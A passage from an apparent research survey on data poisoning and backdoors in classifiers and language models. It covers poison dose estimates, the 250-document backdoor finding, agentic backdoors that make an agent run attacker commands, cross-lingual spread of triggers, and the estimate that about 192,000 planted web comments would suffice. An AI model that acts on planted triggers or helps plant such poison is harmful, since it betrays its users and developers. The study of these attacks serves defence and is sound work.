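Research on classifiers has addressed the effect of size more directly. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, introduced subpopulation poisoning, which targets a single group of inputs. In theory, the number of clean examples in the group limits the dose. If a classifier judges each group only by its own examples, and the smallest group has an expected m clean ones, an attack with fewer than 2m poisoned examples has a better than even chance of changing the classifier. This holds with probability at least

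1 − exp(−m/2)

which is already 99.3% for an m of 10.

In real classifiers, predictions for different groups are less independent. Jagielski and colleagues set each dose as a multiple of the group's size, and no group's accuracy fell to zero, even with twice as many poisoned examples as clean ones. The damage also varied by group. In gender classification from face photographs, accuracy fell from 100% to 60% in the most vulnerable group and by 15.2 points for white people aged 30 to 45.

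Gupta and colleagues also scaled the amount of poison to the size of each group and found that smaller groups were harder to damage. In a dataset of internet comments, a group with 314 examples lost an average of 48 points of accuracy when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones by two to one. A group with 5,541 examples lost 79 points at the same ratio, and the smallest groups lost only about 4. If the dose needed were strictly proportional to the number of clean examples, the same ratio should have done similar damage to all of them.

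At a ratio of two to one, the group of 314 received about 209 poisoned examples and the group of 5,541 received about 3,694. The larger group lost more accuracy, but it also received nearly 18 times as much poison, so this result does not mean that it takes more poisoned examples in total to harm a small group. One possible explanation is a minimum dose, like the a in the earlier formula, below which the model doesn't learn the false pattern at all.

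The minimum group size may depend on the model as well as the group. For one group of 314 comments, the same attack reduced accuracy by 2 points in the smallest model, BERT Tiny, and by 82 points in BERT Medium. For a group of 3,111 comments, the gap between models was at most 22 points. A group can therefore be too small for one model to learn as a distinct category but large enough for another.

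In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) estimated the poison dose directly. For each of 12,317 groups in artificial datasets and 2,736 groups in a set of US census records, they searched for the smallest attack that made a classifier misclassify at least half of the group. Neither the size of a group nor the classifier's accuracy on it before poisoning correlated strongly with the dose.

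A better predictor was how much the classifier would have to sacrifice elsewhere. Rose and colleagues compared the original classifier with one that got the target group wrong but otherwise fitted the clean data as well as possible:

loss difference = L(target classifier) − L(original classifier)

L measures how badly a classifier fits all the clean data. If changing the classifier's answers for a group raises L only slightly, the attack takes little poison. If it raises L a lot, clean examples outside the group counteract the poison, so the attack takes more. In one dataset, two groups of similar size started with perfect accuracy and lay about equally far from the boundary between the two categories, yet one took only half as much poison as the other.

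All of these classifiers were linear, so they separate the categories with a single straight boundary. Moving the boundary for one group almost always affects others, so neighbouring groups probably matter more here than they would in a language model. But the finding still casts doubt on simple counts of rare documents as a measure of vulnerability. A little-known drug that behaves like others in its class may get some protection from what the model has learned about the class, while an isolated fact, such as a minor official's date of birth, would not.

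### Medical misinformation

Medicine is a good place to test this because it includes both common and very obscure subjects, and false answers can hurt people. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in the Pile, a public dataset for training language models. Their institution, NYU Langone, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers and no change in the models' scores on standard benchmarks.

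This shows that a very small percentage of poison can matter, but it doesn't show whether rare subjects need less of it. In a corpus of one billion documents, 0.001% is 10,000 documents. That could be more than the corpus contains on a rare disease, but only a small fraction of what it contains on diabetes.

The benchmark scores could have stayed unchanged because a benchmark that covers all of medicine has few questions on any one subject. A model could get every question about one vaccine wrong and its score would barely drop. The rarer the subject, the less likely a general test is to include it.

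### When a changed answer does not change a decision

Most experiments on untriggered poisoning test whether the model gets the altered fact wrong, but people also use models to write summaries and make decisions that depend on such facts. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether a false answer carries over into a decision.

Eight models were trained on false statements about national capitals, with 1,000 statements for each country. Control models received the same amount of training on true statements. Each poisoned model rated the false capital as more likely than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. Because capitals are among the best-documented facts, this is further evidence that wide coverage in pretraining offers little protection against poison introduced later.

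The models then took part in a guessing game with eight cities, one of which was the true capital of a country and another the false one. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was in a particular group of four cities. A fixed rule then chose the city that best matched the answers. These are the percentages for four of the models:

| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | False city chosen, true training | False city chosen, false training | Correct city chosen, true training | Correct city chosen, false training |
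| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |

Across all eight models, training on false data increased choices of the false city by only 1.7 to 14.4 points. An attacker who wanted to steer these decisions toward that city would have mostly failed, even though the poison worked almost perfectly on direct questions. But correct choices fell by up to 26.4 points, because the poisoned models often gave mixed answers that pointed to a third city. Counting only the errors the attacker wanted would therefore miss much of the damage.

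The design of the game accounts for some of the difference. Its rule can correct any single wrong answer, so a false belief has to affect several answers before the choice changes. The false belief was also already weaker on single questions that separated the true capital from the false one. On these, the poisoned Qwen2.5-0.5B favoured the false side only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for the models trained on true statements.

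A correct direct answer does not guarantee a sound decision either. With 500 false statements per country, the same small model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the correct city to the false one. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way in only about three games. In those 15 cases, the poison had weakened the model's preference for the truth without reversing it, and a test that records only right and wrong answers would miss this.

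Tian and Rizoiu found a similar problem with real misinformation. They trained models on Facebook posts that claimed police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only 7 of those 15 answers included the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other 8.

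Correcting the false capitals also had mixed results. When false statements had replaced the true ones in a Qwen model's training data, later training on the true facts made it prefer the right capital again in at least 96.4% of direct tests. But it chose correctly in the game only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while a model that received the same correction without the poison scored 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the poisoned model scored 82.7% after correction. Clean examples may make the damage less lasting even when they don't prevent the false answer, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

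## Backdoors and the near-constant number of poisoned documents

False statements about a subject compete with true ones, so an attacker should need more poisoned documents when there is more clean data on the subject. A backdoor faces much less competition if its trigger never appears in ordinary text. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that the number of poisoned documents needed for one such backdoor barely changed as the training corpus grew.

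### The same 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research recommended for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, for a total of eight combinations of model size and corpus size. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated each run with three random seeds, which produced 72 models (8 × 3 × 3).

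The researchers tried to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is only visible once the model has learned to refuse them. They scored the output by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

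With 250 or 500 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the share of the data that 250 of them made up is easy to calculate:

- 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 600 million parameters: 420,000 / 12 billion tokens = 0.0035%
- 13 billion parameters: 420,000 / 260 billion tokens = 0.00016%

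If the attack needed a fixed percentage of the corpus, and 250 documents were enough for the smallest model, it would need about 5,400 for the largest.

The minimum number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor was between 100 and 250 in every case, so it could have risen by up to 2.5 times as models grew without the experiment detecting it. A rise that large is unlikely, because models of different sizes began to show the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

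In the main comparison, the larger models were also trained on more clean text, so the effects of model size and data could offset each other. Runs that kept the model size the same but used half or double the usual amount of text help separate these effects. They also suggest that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant, but they cover only a fourfold range of data in the two smallest models.

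### Language switching and fine-tuning

In a second set of experiments, the planted behaviour was a switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published its intermediate versions. They varied the poisoned share of the new data from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, regardless of the poisoned share.

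They also poisoned three versions of Pythia that had been trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. With the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) held equal, all three learned the backdoor after four fully poisoned batches. Four times as much clean training gave no visible protection, much as in the *Nightshade* experiments on existing image generators.

Four batches contain about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. Part of the reason may be that each poisoned example is less effective when many are packed into one batch. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour, and concentrating the examples in a few batches provides fewer adjustments. The finding is that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly depends on the size of the corpus. That number can still depend on the behaviour and on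 how the developer trains the model, so it is not always 250.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the same or to switch language. Language switching took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But in the smallest dataset, changing only the learning rate changed the number needed from 20 to 90, a larger effect than increasing the dataset a hundredfold.

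The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results, with n examples in the whole dataset and d of them poisoned:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^d)

By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and 34 among 100,000. These exact numbers are not very reliable. The matching formula for language switching in GPT-3.5 Turbo gives 32 to 37 examples, well below the 50 to 90 that the experiments needed, and the researchers warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation. The weak dependence on n is better supported because it appears in the raw results.

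The harmful-request experiments provide limited evidence about rarity because the researchers never varied the number of refusals separately from the number of poisoned examples. For every poisoned example, the dataset also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. When the researchers added clean data, they used harmless instructions, although refusals are the clean data most likely to compete with this backdoor.

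### Fading under later clean training

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining, and the pace depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Right after poisoning, the model also sometimes switched to German after a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected those mistakes, which left the backdoor weaker but harder to find by accident.

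Fine-tuning on clean data had a stronger effect. When all the poisoned examples came at the start, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate on Llama close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples were used.

Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by training the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, since German answers stood in for harmful ones. About 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 examples almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. The examples did not contain the trigger, so a developer could use this method without knowing what the trigger is, but would have to know which behaviour to train against.

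Every developer trains models not to comply with harmful requests, at least in English. If this training works only in languages with enough safety examples, a backdoor might last longer in a language with few of them. The experiments used only English and German, so they can't show whether this happens.

### Behaviours that take more poison

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested a wider range of behaviours. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then fine-tuned them into assistants on clean data. Three attacks used a trigger that was meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour a chosen product or a false answer to a factual comparison.

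All but one of the attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. The exception was the attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests, which left poisoned models no less safe than clean ones. The models had failed to produce coherent harmful answers even before safety training, so the training does not explain this result. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models need more poisoned data to learn this behaviour.

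The gibberish attack still worked when poison made up only 0.001% of the data. Zhang and colleagues tested lower rates only for this attack, which they had found to be the most potent, so the result does not show that it needs less poison than the others. The result agrees fairly well with the 72-model experiment. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is 1 million tokens. The next lower rate, equal to 100,000 tokens, had no clear effect. The minimum that Souly and colleagues found is between these two amounts, at 168,000 to 420,000 tokens.

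Harder behaviours seem to need far more than 250 documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. An attack counted as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. These are the success rates, in percent, after all the clean fine-tuning, for a trigger that does not occur in ordinary text:

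| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1 | not tested | 1.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 20.8 | 0.8 |

With 50,000 documents, the attack worked much better on the middle model than on the largest, which had read more clean text. The clean text may have diluted the poison, although the smallest model had read the least and also had a rate below 1%. Each figure comes from a single run. When Hu and colleagues repeated a run, with the largest model and 0.1% poison, the rate varied from 3.8% to 20.0%. The table is good evidence that 250 documents are too few for this behaviour, but it doesn't show how the number needed depends on the size of the corpus.

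The comparison also does not isolate the difficulty of the behaviour, because the agents went through full clean fine-tuning, whereas Souly and colleagues judged their 250 documents successful at the end of pretraining. Some of the failures may be backdoors that the models learned and then lost during that fine-tuning.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 161 fine-tuning runs, success in planting a more complex agent behaviour also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded.

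### A trigger as an empty region

A near-constant number of poisoned documents can still fit the idea that poisoned documents compete with clean data on the same target, if a backdoor's target is the set of inputs that contain the trigger. This is an interpretation of the experiments, and Souly and colleagues do not test it.

In the earlier formula for the dose, a + bm, m would then be the number of clean documents that contain the trigger. For a string that nobody uses, m would be zero and the dose would be the minimum, a. Doubling the corpus adds billions of tokens but almost no documents with the trigger, so the dose should stay the same.

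On this reading, a trigger is a region with the least possible clean data. The 72 models provide a good estimate of *a*, the baseline amount of poison, for one simple behaviour. They provide no information about *b*, the extra poison needed per clean document, which determines whether rare subjects can be poisoned with fewer documents.

The interpretation predicts that a more common trigger should take more poison. Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, found this in a small language model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. They used words of different frequencies as triggers and searched for the smallest poisoned share that made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. That share rose almost in a straight line with the share of reviews containing the word. They drew a line beneath the results as a lower bound, which, with both shares in percent, is:

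poisoned share ≥ 0.15 + 0.092 × share of reviews containing the word

In a training set of 42,500 reviews, a backdoor would need at least 64 poisoned reviews if its trigger word never otherwise appears, and at least 455 if the word appears in 10% of the training reviews. In the earlier formula, a is about 64 and b is 0.092.

Other experiments on text classifiers also found that attacks work better with rare words, but they differ on how much better. *BadNL* (2020) reports only a slight advantage, since the attack succeeded almost every time in most settings. With 5% of the data poisoned, *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) found that the attack was notably more successful with the rarest of four similar words than with the most common. All of these models choose between a few labels, which is much simpler than writing text.

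A rare trigger lets an attacker use fewer poisoned documents, but its rarity can also make those documents easier to find, at least in labelled data. Li and colleagues point out that a defender can look for unusual words that almost always appear with the same label. A common word is harder to spot because many clean reviews with mixed labels also contain it.

The agent experiments complicate this explanation. Hu and colleagues compared the unused string with a more natural trigger, a kind of file path that could appear in a user's request. In the largest model, with 0.1% of the data poisoned, the natural trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the unused string on 10.5%. If being unused were all that mattered, the unused string should have worked at least as often.

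The two tests differed in more than the trigger, so the comparison doesn't refute the interpretation. The unused string was attached to an unrelated task, while the natural trigger was part of requests to set up software, where running a command is a plausible response. File paths of that kind may also be rare in clean web text. But the result does show that how well a trigger fits its surroundings can matter more than how rare it is.

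If this interpretation is right, the figure of 250 poisoned documents is not evidence that rare languages are easier to poison. An invented string is equally absent from English and Khmer, so an attacker doesn't need fewer documents in Khmer.

The number of clean documents containing the trigger matters more when the trigger is something people really write, such as a dialect or a common word. To test this directly, researchers could pretrain several models with the same poison and the same total amount of text, but vary the number of clean documents containing the trigger. Souly and colleagues varied the total amount of text instead. The untriggered attack by Zhang and colleagues had to compete with true statements, but they did not vary the number of true statements.

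### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can also make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, published in November 2026, fine-tuning on poisoned examples alone had little or no effect, but fine-tuning on a mix of clean examples and the same kind of poisoned ones planted a backdoor.

One case relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the trait is not visible there. Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on these lists, which contained no German words. The copy never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

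The effect also appeared with other traits, though its size varied widely:

| Model and planted trait | Poison alone | Poison with clean data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B, answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Small image classifier, misreads marked digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

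The 19th-century persona came from fine-tuning on outdated bird names, and the misaligned answers came from fine-tuning on examples of an assistant gaming the criteria for a task. The training set in the misalignment experiment always had 970 examples, so the mixture that produced 15.7% misaligned answers contained only a fifth as many poisoned examples as the version that produced 6.7%. The rate before any fine-tuning was 4.3%.

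In the digit experiment, the poisoned images showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled as 7. The classifier nearly always misread those digits when they had the patch, whether or not it was also trained on clean data. When clean data was included, it nearly always misread patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s too, so the backdoor had spread to digits that never carried the patch in training.

The proposed explanation is that poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. A model that sees number lists only together with the name can't tell whether the German trait belongs to the task or to the name. It tends to credit the task, which takes a smaller adjustment, so nothing happens in ordinary conversation. Clean lists without the name show that the task is not responsible, which leaves the name. A simple regression model expresses this as:

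T = 1 / (1 + r₂/P + r₂/(r₁ + sC))

T is the fraction of the trait that appears in conversations containing the trigger, P is the number of poisoned examples and C is the number of clean ones. The similarity s runs from 0, when the clean task is unrelated to the poisoned one, to 1, when they are the same. The constants r₁ and r₂ measure how strongly the model resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively.

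The paper's example uses r₁ = 50 and r₂ = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, T is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises T to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task, T stays at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, T can't exceed about 6%, however much clean data there is.

The experiments mostly followed this pattern, and they also show where the effect stops:

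- **No trigger.** Removing the names from all the number lists reduced German answers to 0% in all nine settings tested.
- **Unrelated clean data.** General instructions in place of the clean lists gave 0%. In the misalignment experiment, though, one set of general instructions still raised the rate to 9.7%, while maths problems had no such effect.
- **Too little poison.** With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen learned nothing from 400 poisoned ones, but answered in German 18% of the time after 500.
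- **Too much dilution.** With 500 poisoned lists, two runs peaked at 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but at 0% and 2% with 200,000.
- **A very large dose.** Gemma learned the trait from 200,000 poisoned lists without any clean data, which the formula doesn't explain.

These results are compatible with the idea that a trigger is an empty region. The clean lists don't contain the name, so they make the region's boundary clearer without competing with the poison inside it. Clean examples in which an ordinary list follows the name would compete with the poison, but the main experiments did not include any.

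It is unknown whether clean examples also strengthen backdoors in pretraining. *Homeopathic Learning* tests two small language models and an image classifier, almost always by training a small set of added weights. Souly and colleagues saw no sign that more clean text strengthened their backdoors, but general web text offers much less contrast than lists in an identical format. The *Homeopathic Learning* finding still makes it risky to test suspicious data on its own, since data that seems harmless alone may cause harm after a developer mixes it with clean examples.

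### How far the figure of 250 reaches

The figure of 250 counts only the documents that reach the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that 0.13% of attempts to plant text in website comments survive collection and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would need about 192,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the training set. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and describes this as feasible with automated commenting.

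The leading models are also much larger than any in these experiments. OLMo's public training data has 7.4 trillion tokens, about 28 times as many as the largest corpus in the 72-model experiment. That is a bigger increase than the one from the 600-million-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter one, so it is an extrapolation to say that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant at that scale.

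Some evidence suggests that size alone makes a model easier to poison. Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens with the same share of poison, and the natural trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. Zhang and colleagues found a clear increase with size only for the attack that made models repeat their instructions. Neither team tested models larger than 7 billion parameters. Writing gibberish, the behaviour that could be implanted with the smallest doses of poison, is also among the least useful to an attacker and the easiest for a user to notice.

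## Poison placed in one language and its spread to others

A low-resource language could help an attacker in two ways. Corrupting a model's answers in that language might take fewer poisoned examples than in a major language, or poison placed there might also corrupt its answers in English and other major languages. The near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found does not settle either question, because they did not compare languages. Most research since then has studied how poison spreads from one language to others.

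### Near-complete spread in some models

In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on 5,000 instruction-answer pairs in each of 12 languages. They poisoned 1,000 pairs in each of one or two languages, then tested the model in all 12 with a translated trigger. The planted behaviours were writing a hateful sentence, refusing reasonable requests and mentioning a brand name.

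When only one language was poisoned, the hateful-sentence backdoor worked in that language more than 99% of the time. Poisoning Russian, Japanese, Vietnamese or Chinese also raised the success rate above 50% in some other languages, but the backdoor spread much less from the remaining poisoned languages.

Poisoning Spanish and Indonesian together produced wider spread. These are the average success rates, in percent, for the ten languages without poison, grouped by whether BLOOM's pretraining data included them:

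| Planted behaviour | Five languages in pretraining | Five languages missing from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful sentence | 96.4 | 11.5 |
| Refusal in English | 99.6 | 39.8 |
| Refusal in the prompt's language | 85.3 | 12.7 |
| Brand name | 99.1 | 1.2 |

The missing languages were German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai. German has plenty of web text and is closely related to English, so neither a general scarcity of text nor an unfamiliar script explains why the poison hardly spread to it. This particular model's proficiency in the language seems to have mattered more. The spread also depended on the trigger. When the trigger was the topic of the prompt, the hateful sentence appeared in an average of 63% of tests in the same five languages.

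Poison spread poorly from Spanish and Indonesian to Russian and Japanese, but Russian and Japanese were among the languages it spread from most effectively. A model may therefore need to know a language well for a backdoor to spread into that language, but not for one to spread from it to others.

Backdoors were sometimes easier to remove from the languages they had spread to than from those where they were planted. After further fine-tuning on 500 clean examples per language, the brand-name backdoor still worked every time in Spanish and Indonesian, but its success rate fell from 99.8% to 72.2% in French and from 97.0% to 69.7% in Chinese. The planted refusals faded less than the brand-name backdoor did.

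After fine-tuning on poisoned French or Chinese data, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the planted refusal in more than 99% of tests on average across the 12 languages. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 88.7% after fine-tuning on poisoned Chinese data, but the refusal spread little to Thai. Unlike BLOOM, the OpenAI models received no clean examples in other languages during this fine-tuning, which may have made it easier for the refusal to spread.

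The paper's best-known figure, 99% across 26 languages, comes from a different test, in which all the prompts were in the poisoned language and only the answers were in other languages. GPT-4o could produce the planted refusal in many languages, but the test did not include triggers in all 26. The lowest rates were for answers in Yoruba, at 95.7% after French poison and 88.7% after Chinese.

He and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to spread. Their BLOOM results support this: the largest version gave planted refusals in the prompt's language almost twice as often as the smallest. Gemma and Llama 3 fit the conclusion less well. Llama 3 scores higher than Gemma on general benchmarks, yet it stayed below 12% on the hateful sentence and the English refusals, while Gemma averaged 95% across the 12 languages. Llama 3 often produced the planted behaviour in the prompt's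 own language, which the test did not count, but its rate was still lower than Gemma's when the researchers included those answers.

### Spread that varies with the model and the dose

*Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* (Beniwal, Panda and Singh, February 2025) found much less spread. The researchers trained three models to label the toxicity of sentences in English, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Each language had 4,000 training sentences, and the researchers planted 600, 800 or 1,000 poisoned ones in a single language.

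The main tests used the same meaningless string as the trigger in every language, which probably helped the poison spread. In the BLOOM experiments, an English trigger used in all languages worked more than 95% of the time on average, about 35 percentage points more often than translated triggers.

With 800 poisoned sentences, Beniwal and colleagues report average success rates of 71.6% for Gemma-7B, 18.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 13.5% for Aya-Expanse-8B. They call this cross-lingual transfer, but the averages include tests in the poisoned language itself. Leaving those tests out gives the following averages, in percent:

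| Model | 600 poisoned sentences | 800 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 8.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 57.8 | 66.4 | 13.8 |

Spread between languages in Gemma fell sharply when the dose rose from 800 to 1,000, although more poison should make a backdoor stronger. The tables include no estimate of how much the results would vary between repeated training runs, so the drop may be partly due to chance. The difference between Gemma and Aya at the two smaller doses is much too large and consistent to dismiss as chance.

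Hindi has the least web text of the six languages, so it is the best test of whether poison spreads from a language with less text. The November version of the study (Beniwal, Panda and colleagues, 2025) includes a second trigger, a company name. With 1,000 poisoned sentences in Hindi, this backdoor worked in 86% to 98% of Hindi tests but in at most 1.8% of tests in any other language. Poison placed in the European languages worked in at most 2.2% of Hindi tests. Unpoisoned models made the same errors up to 5.2% of the time, so there is no sign of spread in either direction.

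The meaningless string gave less consistent results. In Llama, Hindi poison worked in about 17% of tests in other languages at the two larger doses. At the largest dose, this was slightly more than for poison in any European language. In Gemma, with 800 poisoned sentences, poison in the European languages worked in 53% to 93% of Hindi tests, but Hindi poison worked in less than 2% of tests in other languages. The backdoor in Gemma therefore spread to Hindi but rarely from it, the reverse of what happened with Russian and Japanese in BLOOM.

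The February paper also reports results for a version of the string in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. In Gemma, the same spread to Hindi fell below 1%. Nearly all the other numbers match those for the first version exactly, so these results are not an independent replication. They still conflict with the paper's conclusion that script makes no difference.

The Hindi results count against the idea that poisoning a less-covered language is a good way to attack better-covered ones. The evidence is limited because Hindi has far more text than a language such as Yoruba, and the models only had to choose a label.

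Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, repeated a simplified version of the brand-name test from *TUBA* on three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In 24 comparisons, poison placed in English or Chinese never worked in another language. But the English backdoor hardly worked in English either, with a success rate of 1% or less in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, so there was little effect that could spread to other languages. The Chinese tests are more informative because the Chinese backdoor worked better in Chinese.

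### How shared representations carry refusals and poison

Multilingual models use many of the same parameters for different languages. If a French prompt and its Vietnamese translation produce similar activations in the middle of the network, training that changes the response to the French prompt will also affect the response to the Vietnamese one. This applies whether the training teaches the model to refuse a harmful request or to obey a trigger.

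A simple model makes the consequence clearer. Let k be the strength of a response learned in one language, and let s be the share of that signal which a prompt in another language produces. The behaviour appears in the second language if

s × k > t

where t is the threshold for producing it. Suppose k is 10 and t is 6. A language with an s of 0.9 scores 9 and shows the behaviour, while one with an s of 0.4 scores 4 and does not. The same calculation covers refusals learned from English safety training and a backdoor learned from English poison.

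On this account, the weak connection that leaves a language with few refusals could also protect it from poison planted in English. Strengthening the connection would bring the language more refusals and more of the poison. This would fit the BLOOM results, where spread was weakest in the languages missing from pretraining. He and colleagues also found that when the backdoor had spread to a prompt, the prompt's activations were closer to those of prompts in the poisoned language than other prompts' activations were. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the explanation is right.

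Ifebi and colleagues also cite fine-tuning attacks that remove a model's safety training. Compromising a model in one language weakened its refusals in others and involved only about 20% of the parameters. In another study they cite, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), fine-tuning on harmless data in a new low-resource language was enough to make a model comply with harmful requests. Low-resource data can therefore damage safety without being poisoned, which makes it harder to attribute a loss of refusals to a backdoor.

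Model size may affect how much of what a model learns in one language carries over to others. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) cites research in which small models gained nothing from cross-lingual transfer in low-resource languages, while larger ones learned robust shared representations. This could help explain the lack of spread in the models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, but not why Aya, a larger multilingual model, showed almost none.

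A single number per language also can't explain why poison spread from English to Hindi in Gemma but not from Hindi to English. The Hindi backdoor may have become tied to features that only Hindi prompts activate. Researchers also haven't settled how much safety training itself relies on representations shared across languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* describes the transfer of safety training to low-resource languages as heavily disputed.

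### From Malay and Javanese to English

The clearest case of poison spreading from smaller languages to larger ones comes from machine translation. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a system on 98.78 million sentence pairs to translate between English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil. They planted 1,024 poisoned pairs in the Malay–Javanese data, which had 430,000 pairs, to attack translation from Indonesian to English, which had 54 million.

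The researchers tried to make the system mistranslate chosen words. The planted error appeared in 18% to 40% of Malay-to-Javanese tests and 13% to 20% of Indonesian-to-English tests, depending on how they made the poison. They had not altered the Indonesian–English data.

Wang and colleagues summarise this as a success rate of about 20% from less than 0.01% poison. The 0.01% must refer to the whole corpus, because the 1,024 poisoned pairs made up about 0.24% of the Malay–Javanese data.

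The 20% also came from a method whose poisoned sentences were in Indonesian and English but filed under the wrong languages. That result shows the danger of mislabelled data more than the spread of poison between languages. The two methods that used Malay and Javanese sentences reached 13% to 14%, which is better evidence of spread. The mislabelled sentences were also the easiest to catch. A language-identification filter that discarded the lowest-scoring fifth of the data removed about half of them.

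A larger dose of poison strengthened the backdoor in the poisoned language pair and in Indonesian-to-Javanese translation, which has the same target language. In other translation directions, the attack's success rate stayed at roughly 20% to 30% however much poison the researchers added.

A second experiment poisoned Tamil–Javanese data. The planted errors appeared in nearly 90% of tests from Tamil into Javanese and about 62% from Tamil into English or Indonesian, but never from English into Indonesian. The trigger words were in Tamil script, which none of the other languages uses. The poison in this system seems to have spread through shared written words, whereas the triggers in BLOOM still worked after translation into another language.

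### Whether a low-resource language takes less poison

None of these four studies held the attack fixed while varying the amount of clean text in the poisoned language, as a test of the poison dose would require:

| Study | Where the poison went | Poisoned examples | Total examples in the poisoned language or pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
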